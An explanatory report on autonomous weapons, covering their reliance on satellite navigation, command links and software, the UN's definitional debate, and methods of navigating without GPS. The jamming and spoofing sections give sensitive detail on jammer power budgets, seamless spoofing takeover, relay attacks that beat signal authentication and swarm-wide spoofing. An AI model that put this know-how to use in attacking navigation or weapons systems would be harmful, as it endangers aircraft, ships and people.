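# Satellite navigation, command links and networked software in autonomous weapons: security weaknesses and arms control

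## What an autonomous weapon needs from outside itself

Autonomous weapons are weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The best-known early ones are defensive guns such as the radar-guided Phalanx, which shoots down missiles close to a ship and entered service with the US Navy in 1980. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), Phalanx searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that most weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were still defensive and worked under human supervision. The only offensive type it identified was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it detects something to attack. Sari expects machine learning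 to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings.

Few autonomous weapons are self-contained. Many get their position and the exact time from satellite navigation (GNSS), which includes the American GPS, European Galileo, Russian GLONASS and Chinese BeiDou systems. Many also have a command link, a radio or satellite channel that carries orders to the weapon and sensor data back to its operators. Nearly all run on networked software, meaning the programs, maps, target descriptions and encryption keys that crews and suppliers prepare elsewhere, copy across a fleet and keep updating. An enemy can attack all three, and some belong to someone other than the army that uses them.

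### Autonomous, remotely operated and guided weapons

The main international attempt to define autonomous weapons comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The December 2025 version of its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), characterizes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts as a LAWS if a human has set the parameters of its targets.

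The GGE adopted its final wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording creates no binding rule, though states agreed in November to open a path towards an agreement (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). It keeps the three tasks of identifying, selecting and engaging, adds that the engagement results in loss of life, and depends on what the system "is capable of" doing. Shortly before the adoption, the GGE's chair stated for the record that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function determines whether it counts as an autonomous weapon (United Nations transcript). On that reading, a drone that its crew normally flies by hand is an autonomous weapon if its software also has a mode for finding and attacking people or vehicles alone. A software update that adds such a mode would bring the drone into the category without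 any change to the airframe.

In a remotely operated weapon, a human chooses the target and carries out the attack over a communications link. Examples include the small quadcopters that pilots in Ukraine steer into vehicles through video goggles, and a large Reaper drone flown by a crew on another continent. Automation may let such a weapon hold its height, follow a route and fly home without help, but it cannot choose a target if the link breaks.

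A guided munition fired at fixed coordinates needs no command link after firing, and nobody can call it back. It still falls outside the characterization of an autonomous weapon, because its crew has chosen the target and the munition only steers. Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, flies to the point its crew entered even if the target vehicle has since driven off. The US Defense Department calls weapons "semi-autonomous" if they are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

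The line between autonomous and other weapons is harder to draw for groups of targets. The chair's recorded understanding was that attackers who have picked out a particular formation have determined a "specific group of targets". If they name only a category and leave the system to determine which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. A drone sent to look for tanks is therefore autonomous, while a missile fired at a particular column of tanks is not. Earlier in the week, Ireland had objected that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer the system operates and the further it travels, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The objection is strong for a weapon that flies for several hours, because the attack rests on what the crew knew at launch unless a link brings fresh information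 on the way.

The weapon's boundary is also somewhat unclear. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari compares the December phrase "functionally integrated" with its replacement in the final text, components "operating together". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station. The newer phrase is looser. One sensor in a network may spot a candidate target, a second may confirm it and a launcher somewhere else may fire. Because this combination can change from one engagement to the next, Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. The GGE's chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. If Sari is right, some of what this section treats as outside the weapon is legally part of it.

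### One attack drone, stage by stage

A composite example is a propeller-driven drone that flies several hundred kilometres and destroys itself on impact. It carries a satellite navigation receiver, an inertial unit (onboard accelerometers and gyroscopes used to estimate the drone's movement), a satellite terminal for the command link, and a camera with image-recognition software.

The crew first loads the mission, which consists of a route, the area the drone may search, a time limit and a target profile, which lists the features that the software will look for in the camera images. Boulanin and Verbruggen found much the same limits on the loitering weapons of 2017, for which humans set the loitering time, area and target category in advance. The area and time limits constrain the drone only while it measures its position and the time correctly.

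At launch the receiver supplies a starting point, and from there the inertial unit tracks the drone's position by measuring every acceleration and turn, but its errors build up. If an accelerometer reading is wrong by a constant amount *b*, the error in position after a time *t* is roughly ½*bt*². If *b* is 0.01 m/s², the error is about 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A satellite fix removes the accumulated error, and the drone takes fixes throughout the flight.

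Over the search area, the drone relies mainly on its camera. The software compares objects in view with the profile. It also uses the drone's own position to convert a spot in the image into a place on the map, so that it can check whether the object lies inside the permitted area. In 2017 such recognition software did badly in cluttered surroundings and poor weather; according to Sari's more recent account, machine learning makes it possible to recognize targets in more dynamic circumstances. Once the software has selected a target, terminal guidance begins. The drone then steers by keeping the object in the centre of the picture and hardly needs its own latitude and longitude any more.

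| Stage | Satellite navigation | Command link | Networked software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission loading | Accurate coordinates for the route and the search area | None to the drone; the crew needs its own channel to headquarters | Heaviest need: planning tools, maps, target profile, recognition model, keys |
| Launch | Starting position and exact time | Final permission, and a test of the channel | Matching versions on the drone and the ground station |
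| Transit | Regular fixes to cancel inertial drift | Optional on a fixed route; necessary for a recall or a new route | Stored maps; new route data if the link works |
| Search | Position, to stay inside the area and to place what the camera detects | Optional for the autonomous drone; necessary if a human is to confirm or cancel | Recognition model and target profile, already on board |
| Attack | Little, once the camera has the target | Necessary only for human approval, a late abort or a report of the result | Tracking software, already on board |

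Two changes to the design would change the table. If a human chooses the target, as in a remotely operated weapon, the weapon needs the link throughout search and attack, and the link has to carry live video, which takes far more capacity than a short order. If the drone instead has no camera and flies to fixed coordinates, there is no search stage, but satellite navigation (or some replacement for it) has to keep working until impact.

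The autonomous version needs software most before take-off, so it does not depend on a network in flight. But a wrong map or a corrupted target profile would already be aboard when the drone leaves, possibly on every drone the crew loaded that day.

### Four ways a dependence can fail

An outside service may be unavailable. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in stronger noise, can block both satellite navigation and command links. *Navigating Without GPS*, a policy paper by Catherine Mignone for Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that Russian forces have disrupted GPS across Ukraine since 2022. It cites Ukrainian assessments from 2024 that found the disruption had degraded the performance of Excalibur and of JDAM-ER, a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided glide bomb. The paper attributes this to jamming and false signals together, so the share due to missing signals alone is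 unknown. A missing signal is at least easy for a receiver to detect, and designers can program a response to it.

False data is harder to notice than missing data. In a 2012 demonstration in New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent counterfeit GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone. The signals indicated that the aircraft was drifting upwards, so the autopilot descended to correct its height. A safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash, although every component on board was working properly. A weapon that receives a forged order or a tampered software update likewise works properly but follows the wrong instructions.

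An enemy may also read a weapon's communications. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had captured unencrypted video from American Predator drones with a commercial program that cost about $26. The interception did not stop the drones from flying, but it revealed where the Americans were looking. A satellite navigation receiver does not have this weakness, because it receives signals without transmitting any for an enemy to decode. Links do, because they transmit. Software carries a similar risk, because an enemy who stole it could learn what a target profile contains and how to avoid matching it.

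Finally, the owner of a service may withdraw it. SpaceX sells the satellite internet service Starlink and a version for governments, Starshield. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. Stronger encryption and better antennas, the usual defenses against enemy interference, cannot prevent this because the operator itself is cutting the service.

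### Less communication, more navigation

Weapons built to do without exposed communications links would avoid that weakness, but they may depend more on positioning. The Belfer Center paper holds that this dependence "scales with autonomy". As a platform moves from remote piloting, through human supervision, to full autonomy, it needs less communications capacity, but its onboard navigation has to become more precise and update more often.

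A remote pilot watching live video can cope with inaccurate position data by recognizing the road, the river and the target and steering accordingly. Without a pilot, something on board has to do that job. The paper gives the example of a loitering munition on a mission of several hours, which needs accuracy of better than a metre at the end but is too small to carry many of the sensors that might replace GPS. Drift from the cruise adds to the error in the final approach, and the munition misses or hits something near the target. Without robust positioning, according to the paper, an autonomous platform has to fall back on remote piloting, which needs a command link, or on dead reckoning, which drifts.

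Replacements for GPS also leave a weapon dependent on outside data. Matching camera images to the ground requires reference pictures, matching the shape of the terrain requires an elevation database, and magnetic navigation requires a map of the Earth's magnetic anomalies that is not yet publicly available at the necessary resolution. Somebody has to collect, check and load this data before launch. Autonomy of this kind makes a weapon less dependent on its command link but more dependent on navigation, which in turn depends more on software.

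But the claim has little support as a general law. The paper's only source for it is the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which is a policy document rather than empirical evidence. The paper also defines autonomy as a platform's ability to know its location, its target and how to get there without continuous human input, so part of the conclusion follows from the definition. The GGE's characterization does not require a weapon to know its location, and it includes weapons for which position hardly matters.

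Terminal guidance reduces even a long-range drone's need for precise navigation. If the camera can find the target anywhere in a view a kilometre wide, navigation only has to be accurate to a few hundred metres, and the image provides the accuracy needed to hit the target. The drone still needs precise positioning to stay inside a permitted area and to tell the intended building from a similar one two streets away, but this is a narrower need than sub-metre navigation throughout the flight.

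With short-range munitions there is less left of it. The accelerometer that put the drone 1.8 kilometres off course in ten minutes would put a missile off by four and a half metres in a flight of thirty seconds, which a homing sensor can easily correct. The American Javelin anti-tank missile works without GPS: the gunner locks its infrared seeker onto a vehicle and fires. (Javelin is not autonomous in the GGE's sense, since the gunner picks the vehicle, but a weapon that picked its own vehicle at the same range would need no better navigation.)

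Stationary defences, and guns like Phalanx that defend the ship they are mounted on, are the clearest examples of weapons that can work without satellite navigation. Phalanx needs a missile's range and bearing relative to its own mount, and its radar measures both, so the ship's location doesn't affect the shot. The position of a gun on land can be surveyed once, when it is installed. Defences need common coordinates and accurate time when they work as a network, with a radar in one place directing a launcher in another, because an error in either one's position or clock causes an error in where the interceptor goes.

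## How satellite navigation is jammed and spoofed

A satellite navigation receiver receives signals but does not transmit any. Satellites broadcast the time and their own orbits, and the receiver calculates its position from how long each signal took to arrive (about 65 to 85 milliseconds for GPS). The signals are extremely faint at the ground, so a jammer can drown them out. Civil signals also follow a published format, so a spoofer can imitate them.

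### From arrival times to a position

Each satellite repeats a code, a fixed sequence of ones and zeros that looks like noise. The receiver generates the same code and slides its own copy in time until the two match best. The size of the shift gives the travel time, and the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives a distance. Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *GNSS Basic Observables*, call this an apparent range, or pseudorange, because it compares two clocks that disagree: the satellite's and the receiver's. In slightly condensed form, the pseudorange to satellite *i* is

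*R*ᵢ = √[(*x*ᵢ − *x*)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*)² + (*z*ᵢ − *z*)²] + *c*(*δ* − *δ*ᵢ) + *e*ᵢ

where

- *R*ᵢ is the measured pseudorange;
- *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ are the coordinates of the satellite when it sent the signal;
- *x*, *y* and *z* are the coordinates of the receiver;
- *c* is the speed of light;
- *δ* is the error of the receiver's clock, and *δ*ᵢ that of the satellite's clock, both relative to the system's official time;
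- *e*ᵢ collects the smaller errors, which come from the atmosphere, the electronics, reflections off nearby surfaces and noise.

The satellite's message gives its coordinates and clock error, and the receiver corrects for part of *e*ᵢ and leaves the rest uncorrected. Four unknowns remain (*x*, *y*, *z* and *δ*), so the receiver needs four equations, one from each of four satellites. It starts from a rough guess of its position, calculates what the pseudoranges would be there, and adjusts the guess until the calculated and measured values agree. An error of one microsecond in the receiver's clock lengthens every pseudorange by 300 metres, but the receiver can solve for this error because it is the same for all satellites. A cheap receiver can therefore obtain accurate time along with its position.

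A fifth satellite gives the receiver a spare equation. If one signal is faulty, the five pseudoranges usually do not fit any single position, so the receiver can detect the fault but not which signal caused it. With a sixth satellite, it can also identify the faulty signal and discard it. Neither check helps if somebody has forged all the signals consistently.

### How little power a jammer needs

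The official American specification, *IS GPS 200N*, guarantees that the civil C/A signal, broadcast at 1,575.42 MHz, reaches a receiver near the ground with a power of at least −158.5 dBW (decibels relative to one watt), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

Suppose a one-watt jammer stands ten kilometres away with a clear line of sight. One watt is 0 dBW. With simple antennas at both ends, the loss over a distance *d* at a frequency *f* is

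*L* = 20 log₁₀(4π*df*/*c*) = 20 log₁₀(4π × 10,000 × 1,575,420,000 / 299,792,458) ≈ 116.4 dB

The jammer's signal therefore arrives at −116.4 dBW. That is 42.1 dB above the satellite's −158.5 dBW, or about 16,000 times stronger.

A receiver can pick out a signal weaker than its surroundings, so the jammer's 42 dB advantage does not by itself prevent reception. The C/A code has 1,023,000 steps a second and carries data at 50 bits a second, which gives 20,460 steps for each bit. By matching all of these steps against its own copy of the code, the receiver strengthens the satellite signal relative to noise-like interference by about 43 dB. This makes the satellite and the jammer about equal, but reliable tracking needs the satellite signal to be several times stronger.

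A jamming signal weakens by 20 dB, a factor of 100, when the distance to the receiver increases tenfold. If nothing blocks the path, a 100-watt jammer at 100 kilometres therefore has the same effect as a 1-watt jammer at 10 kilometres. Hills and the curve of the Earth block the signal to a low-flying drone, but not to a shell near the top of its arc. In a May 2024 report on Russian jamming, the Washington Post described a cone of interference rising from each transmitter, which any passing aircraft or munition has to fly through.

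Jamming of this kind does not affect the satellites themselves. Barnes and Stickings (2018) warned in *The Death of Precision in Warfare?* that anyone could do it with commercially available equipment, and that Western armies had made precision weapons depend on signals an opponent could block.

### How a false signal takes over

Spoofing needs more skill than jamming because the false signals have to resemble the real ones. In the most careful form of the attack, the false signals reach the target's antenna aligned in time with the real ones and are somewhat stronger. The receiver tracks the signal that best matches its own copy of the code, so it moves to the false signals without interruption. The spoofer then shifts their timing gradually. If every pseudorange grows by the same amount, the receiver treats the change as an error in its own clock, so its time becomes wrong but its computed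 position does not change. If the pseudoranges change by different amounts, the computed position moves.

For an autonomous weapon with a permitted search area, a false position is worse than losing the signal. If the computed position is five kilometres west of the true one, the weapon can search ground five kilometres east of the area its crew approved, and its boundary check will still pass.

According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), most commercial drones cannot switch to another navigation method in flight when they lose GPS. Instead, they hover or try to return home.

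A receiver can look for signs of spoofing. One is a rise in total radio power, though a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one may not raise it noticeably. Another is a distortion in the code match where the genuine and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings produce similar distortions, especially when the receiver is moving. In *SemperFi*, Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues designed a drone receiver that also tries to recover the genuine signals from underneath the false ones.

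Drones in a swarm can also check for spoofing by comparing their positions, but this fails if one transmitter shifts them all by the same amount, because the distances between them remain correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot. It is a common-mode failure, in which one fault misdirects many systems at once because they share a component. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes a remedy based on the direction of the signal's source. A transmitter a few kilometres away lies in a noticeably different direction from each drone, whereas a satellite 20,000 kilometres up lies in almost the same direction from all of them.

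### The Texas experiments

The standard reference on taking over a drone is still a 2012 University of Texas demonstration, in which false GPS signals indicated that a hovering drone was climbing, causing it to descend. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which took place on 19 June at White Sands Missile Range, where the US Department of Homeland Security had invited the team. The target was the university's own unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long and weighing about ten pounds, similar to drones that police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin, and the spoofer stood on a hilltop 620 metres away.

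The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height. But its navigation filter, the software that combines sensor readings into one estimate, still used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. A false climb rate was therefore enough to bring the aircraft down. An independent sensor gives only partial protection if the software still uses the corrupted data.

The team briefly controlled the drone in three dimensions. Controlling it precisely was much harder than crashing it, because the spoofer had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and allow for the autopilot's corrections.

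Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) gave a fuller analysis in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate the position and velocity that its navigation system estimates. They distinguish overt attacks from covert ones, which aim to escape detection both by the receiver and by software that compares GPS with other sensors. They tested how receivers' tracking responded to false signals and simulated what a spoofer could do with a drone after capture. They report that the field test achieved "rudimentary control" and ended in a crash after unrecoverable navigation errors. The 2012 article mentions a safety pilot, who was there to keep the aircraft from drifting out of control, but no crash.

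These results apply to drones that rely on civil GPS, so they don't establish what happened to the RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communications and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues considered the claims highly questionable, since the aircraft should have been using encrypted military signals. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) nonetheless recount the spoofing as fact in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*.

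Spoofing has since become much cheaper. In 2012 the Texas team estimated that somewhat more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a spoofer like theirs from scratch, given a year. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) put the hardware for a basic attack at less than $100. By then programmable radios had become cheap and the software was public. A basic attack takes over a receiver less smoothly than the Texas equipment did, but it can still mislead one.

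Interference with satellite navigation has become common. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including airliners, experienced position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realizing it, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (2025) cites OPSGROUP, an association of aviation professionals, which reported that spoofing incidents rose by 500% in 2024, mainly because of wars and the spread of drones. The Belfer Center paper on GPS alternatives says that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than a thousand commercial vessels in a single day in March 2026.

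### Encrypted and signed signals

Encryption has long helped protect military users from forged signals. GPS satellites transmit a second ranging code, the P-code, and replace it with an encrypted version, the Y-code, whenever the system's anti-spoofing mode is on, according to the Global Positioning Systems Directorate. A spoofer without the key cannot generate the Y-code. American forces are now moving to a newer encrypted signal, the M-code.

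Encryption helps less against jamming than against spoofing. The encrypted Y-code has a guaranteed strength of −161.5 dBW, half that of the civil signal, but it has ten times as many steps a second, which gives the receiver about ten times as much to match. The one-watt jammer would therefore need roughly five times the power to have the same effect.

The receiver also needs keys before the weapon is launched. According to Kyiv Post, Western aircraft transfer an enhanced GPS capability to their bombs before release, and it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed MiG-29s and Su-27s can do so. If a designer lets the receiver fall back on civil GPS when it loses the encrypted military signal, an enemy could jam the military signal and spoof the civil one. Some experts suggested that Iran might have deceived the RQ-170 this way.

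Civil signals had no protection of this kind until Galileo introduced Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* describes how a satellite sends its navigation message with a short tag, calculated from the message and a secret key, and broadcasts the key only later. The receiver stores the message and tag until the key arrives, checks that the key belongs to a chain it already trusts, and recalculates the tag. Forgers cannot calculate a valid tag while the key is secret, and by the time the key is public the receiver no longer accepts messages tagged with it. This works only if the receiver already has the time to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the mode, because otherwise it might accept an old key as current.

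OSNMA, which lets a receiver identify navigation data that did not come from Galileo, became operational on 24 July 2025. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* describes it as a first for any global system. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph that uses it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming.

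The time between signal checks also matters for a weapon in flight. The US Defense Department has been testing a comparable scheme for GPS, Chimera, which also hides verifiable marks in the ranging code. Under its design as of 2022, receivers with a separate data connection could check the signal about every six seconds. Those without one could check it only about every three minutes, in which time a drone travelling at 180 kilometres an hour covers nine kilometres.

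### Why a genuine signal can still deceive

A signature shows that a message is authentic, but the receiver calculates distance from the time the message arrives. An attacker can therefore mislead the receiver by changing when the message arrives, without altering its content. The simplest method is to record the signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. The signatures remain valid, and the receiver computes the position of the recording antenna. In principle this also works on encrypted signals, because the attacker does not have to read them.

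Motallebighomi and colleagues showed that an attacker could choose the false position freely. Their equipment received genuine signals near the target, delayed each satellite's signal by a different amount, and sent the signals on in less than 24 milliseconds. Checks that tolerate a delay of many seconds cannot catch this. A commercial receiver reported positions almost 4,000 kilometres from its true location, and in another run it appeared to move along a 2.4-kilometre path around a reservoir. However, the team used receivers that did not verify signatures, because commercial receivers could not yet do so in 2022. It also assumed that the target had no other means of detecting spoofing.

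*Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes an attack by Wang and colleagues on a receiver that checks Galileo's signatures. The attack succeeded because they kept the rebroadcast within the 30 seconds that the protocol allows.

Galileo is introducing a way to authenticate the ranging code itself. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, satellites encrypt one component of their signal, and users download files in advance that contain encrypted stretches of the code. OSNMA later broadcasts the keys to decrypt these stretches, which the receiver can then compare with the signal it recorded. Testing began on 3 December 2025, and encryption is planned for all but three of the satellites within 2026. This makes it much harder to forge one satellite's signal or adjust it separately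 from the others. An attacker could still rebroadcast the whole signal unchanged, but it would arrive late, and a receiver with a good clock of its own could detect the delay.

### Antennas that shut out the jammer

Satellites are spread across the sky, while most jammers sit on the ground in a few directions. Directional anti-jam antennas use this difference by combining the outputs of several small elements so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out. If this weakens the jamming by 30 dB, the one-watt jammer ten kilometres away is only 12 dB stronger than the satellite signal, and the code matching can cope with that. The same antenna can expose a spoofer, because all the false signals from one transmitter come from one direction.

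An antenna with *n* elements can cancel jamming from at most *n* − 1 directions, so an enemy can overwhelm it with more jammers, and a larger antenna adds weight and cost. Ukraine has faced this problem with the Shahed, the long-range propeller-driven drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, said in Ukrinform's *Russia upgrades Shahed drones with new tech, EW protection* that the drones' antennas had gained many protective components and that "it takes more stations to suppress a Shahed", as one would expect if the antennas had more elements.

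### GPS-guided munitions in Ukraine

The best-known figures on jammed weapons concern the Excalibur artillery shell. In 2014 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, gave its accuracy as better than ten metres. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did several months later. The New York Times, as summarized by Kyiv Post, reported that Ukraine fired nearly 3,000 shells on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. Ukraine stopped using the shells and the United States stopped sending them.

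Other accounts describe a faster decline. Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes a statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that the rate fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks, rather than taking months to reach the same low.

Even the more careful numbers are best treated as rough. Crews fired far fewer shells late in the period, and nobody observed where many of them landed. The reported cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, which does not fit the hit rates well. A 55% hit rate at $300,000 per successful strike implies that each shell cost $165,000, while the reported worst case of one hit in 19 at $1.9 million implies $100,000. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and the Ukrainians could not explain why. Kyiv Post adds that faulty target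 coordinates, wrong elevations or skipped programming steps could have caused some of the misses. Jamming remains the most plausible main cause of such a large fall in the hit rate, but the figures do not show how much of the fall it caused.

The misses by JDAM guided bombs in Ukraine may have involved more than simple jamming. Ukraine began using the JDAM kit in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. The US Air Force states that a JDAM without GPS should land within about 30 metres of its target after up to 100 seconds of flight, if the aircraft gave it a good starting position. Inertial error grows roughly with the square of time, so drift alone would take more than ten minutes to reach 1.2 kilometres, longer than a glide bomb stays in the air. Either the bombs followed false signals or they started from a wrong position. A wrong starting position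 is quite possible, because some Russian jammers also scrambled the navigation of the aircraft carrying the bombs.

Manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May 2023. Russia stepped up its countermeasures and the hit rate reached a low in July, but it exceeded 60% for much of the year. Leaked American documents, discussed in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, also suggested that Russian jamming was affecting the bombs.

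Results for other weapons varied widely. One senior Ukrainian official said the guided rockets fired from HIMARS launchers were "completely ineffective" by the war's second year, although Kyiv still officially rated them effective and put the typical error from jamming at 15 metres or more, enough to miss a pontoon bridge. Crews sometimes sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing. The GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft, hit its target almost 90% of the time. The assessment attributed this to its small size, which makes it hard to detect and intercept but does not explain why jamming failed to divert it. The same bomb performed poorly when launched from the ground on a rocket. Britain's Storm Shadow missile held up better against jamming because it can also navigate by matching the terrain below it.

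All these munitions fly to coordinates that a crew entered, so positioning errors affect them more than they affect an autonomous weapon that finds its target with a camera.

Most of the published evidence for the period since 2024 concerns Russian drones, and it is harder to interpret. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports an estimate covering two months by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A drone that vanishes from radar may have followed a false position, run out of fuel or been a decoy. In one attack in December 2025, Russia launched 270 explosive Shaheds and 196 decoys. Ukraine reported shooting down or suppressing 417 of the 466, but did not say how many were stopped by gunfire and how many by electronic warfare. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025), which gives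 these numbers, also reports that spoofing tricked some Shaheds into landing. If so, Ukraine has done in combat to some well-protected military drones what the Texas team did to an unprotected civilian one. Nobody has published a count of how often it works.

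## Navigating without satellites

A drone that loses satellite navigation can still estimate its position in two ways. It can add up its movements since its last known position, or it can compare what it senses, such as the ground below or the stars above, with a stored record. *Defense Navigation Capabilities* (2021), an assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, calls the first method relative and the second absolute. Relative methods work anywhere, but their errors build up, so an absolute method must correct them now and then.

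### How inertial drift grows

An inertial unit starts from a known position, speed and orientation. It adds up the accelerations it measures to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. It neither sends nor receives signals, so an enemy cannot jam or spoof it. But it also adds up any sensor errors, first in the velocity and then in the position.

Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*. After a time *t* the velocity is wrong by *bt*. The position error is the velocity error summed over the flight:

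Δ*x* = ∫₀ᵗ *bτ* d*τ* = ½*bt*²

If *b* is 0.0098 m/s², a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error is about 18 metres after one minute (½ × 0.0098 × 60²) and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes, the figure given earlier.

This simplification leaves out the gyroscopes, which measure turns and can cause larger errors. If a gyroscope drifts, the computer's estimate of which way is down slowly tilts, and it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration. For a constant drift rate *ω* (in radians per second) and gravity *g*, the position error after time *t* is roughly *gωt*³/6. A gyroscope that drifts by ten degrees an hour adds an error of 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten.

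The formula also ignores errors in the starting speed and heading, and errors that change with temperature or vibration. On long flights, however, it overestimates the position error. A navigation computer keeps recalculating the direction of "down" as it moves around the Earth, so a steady accelerometer error produces a position error that rises and falls with a period of 84 minutes. After an hour, the formula gives an error of 64 kilometres, but the real figure for the same accelerometer would be nearer 8.

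Better sensors slow the drift but don't stop it. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports flying a high-end inertial unit whose initial accelerometer error was at most a tenth of that in the example. With only an airspeed sensor to help it, the unit's position estimate was off by 19 kilometres after a 365-kilometre flight.

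Sensors that measure motion with atoms may eventually drift far less. In 2024, Boeing flew an aircraft for four hours without GPS, using several of these quantum sensors (Kekeris, 2025, *Beyond GPS*). The Belfer Center paper estimates that regular use on small platforms is five to ten years away.

### Matching camera images to a map

A downward-facing camera can supply an absolute position. Software picks out distinctive points in the camera image, finds the same points in a stored satellite picture with known coordinates, and calculates the camera's position. The Tomahawk cruise missile has used a form of this method since 1986.

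*NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) describes a current version that runs on a small onboard computer. It produces one or two fixes a second and tracks motion between them with the camera and an inertial unit. On five flight sequences at heights of 60 to 150 metres, the typical error was 2.94 metres, about 3.5 times smaller than with motion tracking alone. The tests included speeds of two and four metres a second, while a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second. Speed matters because the software searches only a small patch of the satellite picture around where the drone is likely to be. Even at four metres a second, it had to predict that location from the drone's velocity to avoid many failed matches.

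Photographs of the same place differ with season and light. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) therefore describes a method that matches the arrangement and shapes of buildings against a public database of building outlines. The method was tested on seven real flights of up to 3.2 kilometres at a height of about 100 metres. Given only that the drone was within nine kilometres of a particular point, the software located it on every flight, with final errors between 4 and 38 metres. With a radius of 12 kilometres, it failed on two of the seven flights, because the larger area contained more buildings and so more arrangements that looked alike. The method needs buildings, so it does not work over forest or open steppe.

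All camera methods require a view of the ground. They fail when there is cloud below the drone, and may fail in darkness, in smoke or over open water. Flying very low also causes problems, because walls and treetops seen from 20 metres don't look much like a satellite picture.

### Terrain shape and magnetic anomalies

Terrain matching uses ground heights instead of images. A radar or laser altimeter measures the terrain along the flight path, and software looks for the same rises and dips in an elevation database. Cruise missiles have done this since 1983. The method works through cloud but poorly over flat ground, and the altimeter's transmissions could reveal the weapon.

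A 2025 German competition at the Erding airbase in Bavaria was a rare independent test of low-level flight without satellites. The organisers set a nine-kilometre course to be flown below 25 metres and handed out the waypoints on paper half an hour before the start. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning drone, which used a laser scanner to build a small height map of its surroundings. It kept only the sharp edges of tall objects such as trees and buildings, and compared these with public survey data. It tracked many candidate positions at once (a technique known as a particle filter) and dropped those that did not fit.

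With the map, the drone's typical error over flights of about a kilometre was between 6 and 11 metres. Without it, the drone's motion tracking had errors of between 8 and 53 metres. On two of the six competition flights, however, correcting the position with the map made it slightly less accurate. Batteries and hardware faults, rather than navigation errors, usually ended the flights, and none came close to nine kilometres.

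The other results were much poorer. Of nine teams, only three flew more than 100 metres autonomously. Some tried using satellite pictures, which were highly unreliable at that height. The winners' compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in places, and their motion tracking drifted sharply when the vibration-damping mount failed.

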